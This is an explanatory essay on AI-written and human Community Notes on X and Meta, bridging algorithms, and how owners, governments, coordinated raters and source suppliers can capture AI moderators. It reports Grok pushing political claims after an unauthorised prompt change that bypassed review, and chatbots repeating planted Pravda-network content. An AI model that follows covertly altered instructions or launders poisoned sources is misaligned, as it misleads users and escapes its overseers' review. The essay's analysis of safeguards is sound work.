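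With these numbers, a note's quality is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.2, so the 20 opponents count for as much as the 80 supporters. A note that everyone on one side rejects cannot score above 0.3, so a united minority can block it. But a note that everyone on the larger side supports needs support from only four of the 20 people on the other side to reach 0.40.

X's system also has a filter that directly holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), an evaluation for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes heavy regulation of platforms. Such a note can have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and still stay in the queue.

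### From majority voting to bridging

Until 28 February 2022, the system was closer to a majority vote, and a note counted as "helpful" if at least 84% of raters said it was. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the change, the estimated positions of both contributors and notes were less sharply divided into two camps. The same happened among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers alone do not explain the shift.

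Because those positions come from the bridging model itself, the researchers also mapped who had rated whom well or badly. A measure of how cleanly people split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. People criticised one another more, but less often along party lines. Bertani and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have learned to earn writing privileges by rejecting notes, since pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking that a source supports a claim.

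The evidence that notes improved is weaker. The model's estimate of note quality did not change significantly. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones higher average scores (28.8 against 15.5), but the gap could easily be due to chance. The study also had no comparison site that kept majority voting, so the growth of the programme or other events in 2022 may explain some of the change in behaviour.

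### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes on 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, each labeled as AI-written. Human volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

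In the raw figures, 18.02% of human notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 13.07% of AI notes. But the AI notes usually arrived late, because X passes a post to an AI writer only after enough users have flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, volunteers had written 66.0% of the human notes before the AI note appeared. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes.

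A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even if raters like it just as much, because the algorithm pulls every quality score towards zero with the same strength however many ratings the note has. If the pull weighs as much as five ratings, a note that would score 0.50 with unlimited ratings would score 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.44 after 40, so it would pass a threshold of 0.40 only after 40. Many AI notes were also on posts that no volunteer had written about, which may have attracted fewer raters.

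Li and Bakker tried to remove this disadvantage in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of the notes' final status, accounting for how generous each rater was and how each note fared overall. They sorted raters into three groups by position. The table combines their published estimates into an average rating from 0 to 1 for each group.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
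|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better with raters across the political spectrum. AI notes did have the higher average in all three political groups, but nearly all of the gain came from the left and centre. Their more detailed model, which treats political position as a continuous scale, implies that the advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right but not until about −1.0 on the left. Raters to the right of +0.55 would prefer human notes.

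The sources may be part of the reason. AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as human notes did (7.7% against 1.6%), and also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often. Human notes relied much more on other posts on X. Republicans' trust in well-known news outlets tends not to follow experts' ratings, so citing sources that experts rate highly may not make a note more persuasive to them. The study did not test this explanation, and the kinds of posts the AI writer chose to correct could also have mattered.

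The other method used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so the same people judged each note. The average quality score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, a small but statistically significant difference. AI notes also reached "helpful" status more often, at 2.40% against 1.89%, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons. Even this method can't remove the effect of reading one note before rating the next. Overall, the results suggest that people slightly preferred the AI notes.

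Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But raters said the note was not needed in 36.6% of unfavourable or lukewarm ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes treated jokes, satire and opinions as factual claims. On Mill Road, for example, it might answer Dan's remark about the bins with the council's collection statistics.

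### Why another evaluation found twice the success rate

Purnell examined all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0% of AI notes reached "helpful" status, against 8.9% of human notes. This appears to contradict Li and Bakker's raw comparison, but Purnell compared AI and human notes on different posts. In Li and Bakker's study, human notes on posts the AI had also chosen reached "helpful" status 18.02% of the time, about twice the rate for human notes across the site. Users have already asked for a correction on the posts that reach AI writers, and those posts probably attract more raters. Much of the gap in Purnell's data may therefore come from the choice of posts.

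Purnell also calculated a "verdict success rate", which counts only notes that ended up as "helpful" or "not helpful". By that measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. This avoids penalizing writers when too few people rate a note, but it omits about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes. The omitted notes include those that the filter held back because only one side liked them. A writer whose notes pleased one side would therefore have many of them excluded instead of counted as failures, so the 88.8% is poor evidence that AI notes bridge political divisions.

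Purnell counted 304 ratings for every AI note that reached the public and 908 for every human one. Volunteers' ratings are the scarcest resource in the system, and by this measure AI notes yield about three times as many published notes per rating. Raters complained about unnecessary notes here too, in 50.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes.

### Whether AI notes add coverage

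Miller and colleagues report that over four weeks in June 2026, the largest AI writer, which X operates, wrote 41% of all proposed notes. It accounted for 52% of the notes that reached the public and used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

It did this by discarding most of what it wrote. In June, the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 reached "helpful" status. One model predicts which posts will get a "helpful" note, another drafts notes after training on what raters approved of in the past, and others reject weak drafts. After publication, software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Counting the deleted ones, about 9% of its notes succeeded, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than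 those of some of the most prolific human writers.

This design spares volunteers from rating notes that are unlikely to succeed, but the models learn what raters are likely to accept, not what is true. The two will often coincide, since raters value good sources. When they differ, an accurate correction on a divisive subject is less likely to pass the filters. Miller and colleagues did not report how many notes on political subjects the system dropped for this reason. They report that X's longest list included 73.4% of the posts on which a human note eventually succeeded, and that the posts left after the first filter included only 55.8%.

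Among posts with a publicly visible note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that AI notes add to human ones, and infer that volunteers who saw an adequate AI note felt no need to write another. But volunteers may also have missed those posts, or become used to letting the software handle them. The number of "helpful" notes per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026, but this before-and-after comparison cannot show how many of the notes people would have written themselves.

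Purnell's monthly figures give some support to the idea that AI notes added to volunteers' notes rather than replacing them. Volunteers wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to around 8,000 in February 2026, and the lowest human figure came from an incomplete March. At that point, AI accounted for only about an eighth of new notes. Its share has since more than tripled, so the early stability is a poor guide to whether volunteers will keep writing.

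### Notes that Grok drafts and people revise

X has also tried to combine human and AI writers. In "collaborative notes", introduced in February 2026, an experienced volunteer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to 5 May 2026.

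Feedback improved the notes, with both the last and best versions scoring significantly higher than the first draft. Notes with more revisions improved more, though rarely steadily. Volunteers most often challenged a claim (40.1% of suggestions), judged whether the post needed a note (21.4%) or asked for more context (15.7%). The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements. Whether a suggestion was verifiable, for example by including a link, made no clear difference, but that analysis covered only 285 revisions.

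Despite the improvement, just 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed. Each new version has to collect ratings from scratch, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. Carrying ratings forward, as they propose, might help more than improving the drafts. Collaborative notes also tended to cover neglected posts. Of the posts that had one, 76.5% had no other proposed note, and these posts may have been harder to write about or less visible.

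The volunteers who took part were more politically divided than other raters and had rated far more notes. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, January 2026) suggests one way to help such people work together. In its experiment, 432 people wrote notes on political posts alone, then in pairs through a chat window. The researchers told a random selection of the pairs which party each partner supported. Experts and 1,610 other people, all Democrats or Republicans, then rated the notes from 0 to 10.

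On average, experts gave the individual notes 2.9 and the joint notes 3.4. Everyone wrote alone first, so some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. This does not affect the comparison between pairs, in which working together raised the experts' score by 0.76 when the partners did not know each other's party and by 0.16 when they did. Scores from Democratic and Republican raters rose by about half a point in the first case and did not rise in the second.

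Mixed pairs improved notes on Republicans' posts by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans, but the make-up of the pair made no clear difference for Democrats' posts. A forum that wants help from both sides should therefore probably let people argue about the wording without showing them each other's party.

### Accurate notes that the public never sees

The bridging requirement keeps out many bad notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate. The requirement limits which notes appear under a post, but it doesn't stop other notes from spreading elsewhere. *Columbia Journalism Review* describes how a screenshot of an AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests spread a false claim before volunteers had finished rating the note.

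The drawback is clearest in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, when posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press feed had updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with a combined 25 million views, approximately. Of these, 51 notes corrected the claim, many by citing the county's official results, and eight defended it.

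None of the 60 notes appeared. The requirement stopped all eight false notes, as it should, but also all 51 accurate ones. Nearly all of the notes had plenty of ratings but no consensus, so lack of attention was not the cause. In the worked example above, one side could hold a note's quality at 0.3 by rejecting it unanimously. Partial rejection has the same effect if the other side's support is also incomplete.

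An early version of one collaborative note made matters worse. Grok correctly confirmed that results sites had briefly displayed the numbers in the screenshot, but did not check whether Pratt had really received no votes. A later version corrected this. The raters had blocked the mistaken version too, so the requirement worked in that case, even though it also kept the public from seeing the better evidence.

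DiResta has since built an AI writer to check claims about the 2026 midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she describes approving each note herself before it goes to raters. Straightforward facts, such as polling hours, are relatively easy to check, but someone with local knowledge has to investigate rumours about a particular video or batch of ballots. Many state and local government websites also block automated access, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist to publish what an election official has already explained. AI can remove the delay in writing a note, but finding out what happened still takes time, and even a prompt, accurate note may fail to win raters' approval on a partisan subject.

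Estimates of how many accurate notes go unseen depend on what is counted. Juncosa and colleagues cite research showing that, over four years, 13.55% of posts with a proposed note displayed one, after an average wait of 26 hours. AP's *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail* describes a 2024 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which accurate notes did not appear on 209 of 283 misleading posts about elections.

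| What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts on X with a proposed note, over four years | 86% never displayed one |
| Misleading posts about the 2024 US elections in one sample | 74% did not display an accurate note |
| Accurate notes on the Los Angeles vote claim, June 2026 | None of 51 appeared |
| All notes on X, autumn 2026 | 88% were awaiting more ratings |

These figures are not interchangeable. The 86% includes posts whose notes were wrong or unnecessary. The Los Angeles notes come from one especially partisan dispute, and the campaign group chose posts that it considered misleading. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports a higher figure from NewsGuard, which said that 93.1% of false claims about the midterms had no note. The published account does not explain the calculation, so it is unclear how many of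 those claims had a note waiting for approval.

The 88% also combines notes that had too few ratings with notes that had enough but still got no verdict. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes waiting in June had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for success. If the same split held in the autumn, nearly half of all notes on X were in the first group and about 40% were in the second. That 40% is a rough upper limit on the share of notes that the bridging requirement leaves undecided. Nobody has measured how many of them are accurate. Researchers could estimate that number by having fact-checkers and a politically balanced panel judge a random sample.

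Notes that do appear often come too late. Bertani and colleagues report that a typical post on X collects half of its reposts within about six hours. Purnell found that notes that reached a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours to do so if written by AI and 6.3 if written by people, counted from when the note was written, not from when the post went up. X's AI writer proposes notes sooner than people do on many posts, but it can't make raters agree faster.

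### What people agree to publish

Community Notes are displayed when people from different sides find them helpful, but they don't necessarily correct a claim. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the November 2026 midterms. Meta had replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a version of Community Notes. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, concerned US politics.

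Some notes corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers could not flag under the old rules. Many others offered opinions or needless context instead of checking a fact. A language model sorted the notes by subject, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its decisions in a 5% sample, so the share that was political is approximate. Meta publishes only the notes that succeed, so outsiders can't calculate how many accurate ones it left unseen. X also releases the rejected and undecided notes, and DiResta needed that data to count the 51.

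If bridging fails, a false post stays up without a correction. That is serious during an election, but readers are no worse off than they would have been without the system, and nobody's comment is removed. If a majority vote fails, the larger side can attach its own view to other people's posts. Bridging therefore suits a forum that wants its notes to carry some authority with everyone. It is a poor choice as the only way to tell readers about a fact that one side refuses to accept, such as an official vote count. DiResta, who supports Community Notes, argues for using it alongside professional fact-checking.

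The Mill Road page couldn't run X's algorithm, which needs about ten ratings per note and a long record of ratings to work out each rater's viewpoint. The newspaper could apply the same principle by asking one volunteer from each side to approve a note before it appears under a comment. Either volunteer could block a note, so a link to a traffic count might appear, but a note telling Tom that he is wrong probably would not.

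## Who controls the moderator

Even if the newspaper asks one volunteer from each side to approve notes, someone at the newspaper has to choose the volunteers. Four parties are well placed to control an AI moderator for their own ends, and each acts on a different part of it.

| Party | What it acts on | What it might do on the Mill Road page |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the forum or the model | Instructions and training | Tell the model to treat criticism of the council as off-topic |
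| State | The company, through orders, threats or licences | Threaten to withdraw the council's advertising unless "misleading" comments disappear |
| Organised users | Reports and ratings | Rate every note that helps the other side as unhelpful |
| Suppliers of sources | What the model can find and trust | Publish the only traffic figures for the side streets |

All four could do this without changing a word of the sourcing or relevance rule that residents see at the top of the page.

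### Owners and their instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users inside threads on X, often because someone has asked whether a post is true. xAI bought X in March 2025. Like other chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company supplies before each conversation. These instructions can tilt a public argument much as a moderator's instructions can. Faulty instructions caused three public scandals in 2025.

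In February Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, in a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). IT-Online quotes the statement as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for the February incident. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers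 around the clock.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed further prompt changes in July after Grok gave racist responses. By then outsiders could read the published prompt, which had gained a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI later blamed a different set of old instructions in separate code, which had been active for 16 hours and led Grok to echo the posts it was answering. The published prompt had therefore left out some of the instructions that shaped Grok's responses.

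Outsiders can't check xAI's account of who made these changes or why. If the account is true, at most a few people, perhaps only one, changed what Grok told users across X without the company's approval. If it is false, the owner made the changes deliberately.

X also supplies most AI-written Community Notes. In September 2026, six accounts wrote more than 90% of all notes by AI writers and 55% of all notes that reached the public (DiResta, 2026, *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd*). X runs all six. In May, Indicator had described the people behind the AI notes as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Outsiders learned of X's role in the autumn, when its engineers published a paper and the AI writer's code, more than a year after X first allowed AI writers.

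X argues that its AI writer competes on equal terms. Miller and colleagues say that the writer runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface, and must earn its daily limit like any other writer, while volunteers decide which notes appear. DiResta replies that X has a cost advantage. X runs its own models and can search its own posts for free, whereas an outsider has to pay for Grok or for access to the same posts, which are among the most commonly cited sources in notes. Of the 65 accounts, including X's own, that had started the trial for AI writers, 32 went on to submit a note to raters and 19 were still active.

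Because notes need volunteers' approval, X would find it hard to force a slanted correction onto a post, but easier to leave a post uncorrected. Many posts that display a note have only AI notes, so if X's software skipped a favoured politician's posts, human writers might not correct them. Musk, X's owner, also has a stake in some of these disputes. DiResta points out that he was among those who amplified the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count.

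Nobody has shown that X's AI note writer avoids particular people. Testing this would require a list of the posts it considered and declined, but Miller and colleagues report only totals for each stage. X has published the prompts, but they would not settle the question. One of the two models that draft the notes is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, and its prompt is short because that training already shapes its behavior.

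### Governments, courts and licences

A government can influence moderation by pressuring the company that runs the software, without touching the software itself. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a congressional committee that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Donald Trump said "probably" when asked whether his threats against Zuckerberg had prompted the change. Neither remark proves that pressure caused a particular decision, but both parties in Washington had reason to think it might.

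Meta has since handed much more of the work to AI. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of them in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models catch 10% more violations than human reviewers did and make 13% fewer mistakes. Some of its staff think the change is too fast and has too little oversight. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that Meta's 8,000 job cuts in May included safety staff, and predicts that the harm will be greatest in countries with little political or commercial leverage over the company.

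Like any overall error rate, the 13% figure doesn't show whom the remaining errors hurt. Mistakes could fall from 100, with 50 against each of two candidates, to 87, with 60 against one and 27 against the other. The first candidate would then be worse off.

In Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. One example was an automatic translation that turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("presidiário") into one calling him a future president. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had also been treated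 unfairly.

On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Four days later it gave the company 24 hours to prove it had not restricted either of them. Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Prosecutors said Meta had still not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate, which the court had required. They also argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which made a purely technical cause less believable. Lula won, and the court has yet to decide on a fine.

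The case can look like a state protecting voters from a foreign company, or like a president's campaign using the state to improve his reach. The order supports the first reading, because it required equal treatment for both candidates and did not change the wording of Meta's rules. But the order's value depended on an independent court. A government that controlled its judges could issue the same order and then decide for itself what counted as equal treatment.

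Some states regulate the models directly. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 sets out a test for this. A company must have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. The second requirement makes the censorship harder to notice, because users would easily spot it if a model refused every political question.

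When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users quickly found that its app would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Training can build such restrictions into a model, and a forum elsewhere that downloads the model would not see them in its own prompt. They probably don't affect how the model judges comments about speed limits, but it would be worth using a matched-comment audit to test whether they affect how it judges comments about Taiwan.

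Democracies can also influence AI models through what their governments buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy language models only if they met his administration's definition of ideological neutrality. The order covers government purchases, but a supplier may prefer to sell the same model to everyone.

### Organised users and their ratings

Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, partly to stop one camp from taking over. Indicator found a group that seems to have exploited this requirement during the 2024 British general election. On 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts, five accounts wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes unhelpful. An unusually large share of the corrective notes lost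 their "helpful" status and disappeared from public view. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. It is not known who ran the accounts.

The group did not always succeed, and some of its objections were right. Other Conservative supporters presumably disliked the same notes, so the five accounts may not have caused every disappearance. Still, the way bridging scores are calculated makes their influence plausible. In the earlier example of 100 Mill Road residents, the note linking to a traffic count had the support of 56 of the 80 people in favour of the lower limit and 14 of the 20 against, which gave it a quality score of 0.5. If five of those 14 changed their ratings, support among opponents would fall from 70% to 45% and the score to 0.375. That is below the threshold of 0.40, so the note would be hidden even though 65 of the 100 residents still found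 it helpful.

X's real system has more steps than this, but researchers at Indiana University, using simulated ratings, also concluded that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes. The same tactic works much less well for publishing a false note, which needs support from both sides. Organised raters can therefore mostly just block corrections, which may be all an election campaign wants.

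*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined the complete public record of Community Notes from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. This concentration grew before it levelled off. Volunteers who rate hundreds of notes may simply be conscientious, but the outcome of many notes still depends on relatively few people.

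Contributors write notes under pseudonyms, which hide their identities. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity company that used an automated process to write notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Readers probably benefited from the warnings, but they could not tell that a company with a product to sell was writing them.

### Suppliers of sources

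Anyone who enforces a sourcing rule beyond checking for a link has to decide which sources count, and publishers have a strong interest in that decision. Wikipedia keeps a public list of sources that its editors have repeatedly discussed and summarises their conclusions about each. In 2017 editors judged the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, generally unreliable. In June 2024 they judged the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Dozens of Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation to intervene, and the Foundation answered that volunteers make such decisions.

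In the autumn of 2025 Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, called for an end to its source blacklists, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about what he saw as left-wing bias in the site's ratings of sources. The critics have a fair point that a list of approved outlets can carry its compilers' politics into every article. But each entry links to the discussions behind it, so a critic can read the reasons and reopen the argument. A language model's ratings of the same outlets come with no such record, although Wikipedia's judgments may well have influenced them during training. In a conversation with Facciani, who writes a newsletter on misinformation, DiResta describes this as the next stage of the contest over information, since whoever influences Wikipedia and other reference works can influence what chatbots repeat.

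A cruder method is to publish so much text that software keeps coming across it. The Pravda network, a group of websites that researchers have linked to a Russian state operation, republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attracts few human readers. The rating company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly when a question concerned something that better sources had barely covered. They concluded that these gaps in coverage were a more likely cause than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

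The studies addressed different questions, so the 33% and 5% figures could both be right. For a local forum, Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is more worrying. One plausible page might be the only result for a search about the side streets off Mill Road, so influencing that search wouldn't take millions of articles. Well-run sites add to the shortage of reliable pages by keeping bots out, as DiResta found with election offices, while anyone who hopes to influence AI has good reason to let them in.

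Crowdsourced corrections can also expose people to doubtful sources. ActiveFence, a company that sells moderation services, examined 2,018 posts that promoted Pravda content, 156 of which had Community Notes. Its *Hijacking Community Notes* reports that 12% of these notes, or about 19, backed the content. ActiveFence profits from alarm about manipulation, and sincere believers could have written those 19 notes.

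### Capture before AI

People captured moderation systems long before AI could interpret text. Between at least 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and they reverted and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares it with Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in size and age and faced similar threats but was not captured. Based on interviews with members of both, the paper proposes three reasons for the difference: Croatian Wikipedia was a valuable target, its early administrators were slow to appoint new ones, and its members relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules.

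Two Wikipedia editions are too few to prove which of these factors mattered most. The Croatian case is still useful because the capture was publicly visible. Wikipedia records every edit and every block, and in 2013 Croatia's education minister told pupils not to rely on the site. Even so, the group that had captured the edition kept control for years longer, until Wikipedians from outside the Croatian community intervened.

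Taking control of an AI moderator requires fewer accomplices than taking control of a human team. The Croatian administrators had to recruit one another, stay on good terms and keep up the work for nearly a decade, and any of them could have refused or told a journalist. Anyone with access to an AI moderator's prompt can edit it alone, without relying on moderators who might resign. The edit also takes effect on every thread at once, whereas human moderators would apply a new instruction unevenly and some would ignore it. Edits can be reversed quickly too, as when xAI withdrew Grok's instructions within days.

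Written instructions are also easier to examine than people's loyalties. Critics of the Croatian administrators had to show a pattern across thousands of edits, each with an excuse, while a critic with a copy of an AI moderator's prompt can run it on the same comments with the sides reversed and compare the results. This advantage shrinks when the bias comes from training, because there is no written instruction to examine, but a critic can still test the model's decisions if its owner allows access.

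### What the safeguards constrain

In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In 2026 the group published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a title that no longer fits its demand for temporary use. Most proposals still include transparency and easy appeals, along with measures that divide control among more people. No single safeguard fully constrains all four parties.

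| Safeguard | Owner | State | Organised users | Suppliers of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and prompts | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Open logs | Yes, if complete | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Open scoring code and data | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Reasons and appeals | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Competing moderators | Yes, with equal access | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rules chosen by each community | Yes | Partly | No | No |

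Publishing a moderator's rules and prompts makes it risky for an owner to write an openly partisan instruction, and would expose one that a government had asked for. If the prompt names approved sources, publishers and their critics can see the list and dispute it. But as the Grok case shows, somebody has to confirm that the published text is the one in use, and instructions can sit elsewhere in the software. Readers can't check either from a copy of the prompt, but an outside auditor with access to the running system could. Publishing the rules also does nothing to stop coordinated raters, because they work within the rules.

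A public log of what the moderator decided and when lets outsiders find patterns that no single decision reveals. Its most important entries may be the cases in which the moderator did nothing. The journalist Alex Mahadevan runs a small AI notewriter for political claims and publishes every step, from the posts it saw to the notes it submitted (*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*). A similar log from X's writers would show whether they skipped anybody's posts. Recording official requests would also constrain governments, except where the law forbids the company to disclose them, and recording sources would show which websites the moderator relied on. Croatian Wikipedia remained captured despite its excellent logs, so a log also needs a reader with the power to act on it.

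X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and the ratings it uses. The 2026 study of hyperactive raters used both to simulate how outcomes would change if participation were different. The code for X's AI writer also lists the accounts it has used. Without such data, the role of X and of the most active raters would be much harder to see. Meta does not release this data for its notes. Openness also helps manipulators, who can study the same code, but the British group apparently managed with five accounts and a rough idea of how consensus worked.

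The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their content. The platform has to tell them why it removed the content and whether it used automated means, and it can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Users who lose may go to independent dispute bodies, whose rulings do not bind the platform. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

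These rates cover only decisions that someone challenged, so they don't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong. They do show that platforms themselves found tens of millions of mistakes in their first decisions. Appeals can also correct those mistakes unevenly. Suppose software wrongly removed 100 comments from each side of the Mill Road debate, and supporters appealed 60 of their removals but opponents appealed only 20. If every appeal succeeded, 40 supporters' comments and 80 opponents' comments would still be missing, even though the software had made the same number of errors on each side.

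The speed of review matters as well. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Its spokesman first blamed unusual levels of activity, then said a day later that security software had wrongly suspended the account in response to an AI tool reading profiles in bursts. Wallace reports that the organisers could not get back into the account for several hours. An appeal granted the next morning would have come after the protest was over. Brazil's presidential campaigns obtained a two-hour review, but ordinary users there have no court order to back their complaints.

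Appeals work best against an owner's careless errors and false reports by organised users. They help against a government only if the person deciding the appeal is independent of it. They can't fix a missing note or a source that misled the moderator.

**Competing moderators.** When several writers can propose a correction, a post that one of them ignores may still get a note from another, and a government that wants to influence the notes has to pressure more than one company. Writers that search in different ways are also less likely to be misled by the same planted page. X's open interface allows for several writers, and DiResta's and Mahadevan's projects show that outsiders can use it. There is little competition so far, since the six accounts have a 90% share. X could increase it at little cost by giving outside writers free access to the posts that its own writers can search. Competition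 among writers does not constrain organised raters, because the same pool of raters judges every writer's notes.

When each community chooses its own rules, as on Reddit's subreddits and Mastodon's servers, members can leave one set of moderators for another, which limits what any owner or government can impose on all of them. This arrangement also creates many small targets for capture. Croatian Wikipedia governed itself, and its administrators captured that self-government. If communities write their own rules but rent the same model, a change to that model affects all of them, however carefully each has drafted its rules.

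The Mill Road newspaper is both owner and publisher, so it can't credibly vouch for itself. It could publish its prompt with a dated record of every change, log the comments its software flagged, and let a local college run the matched-comment audit on the live system without notice. These measures wouldn't stop twenty campaigners from reporting every comment they dislike. The newspaper would also need someone who knows the town to read the reports and tell coordinated complaints from widely shared ones.
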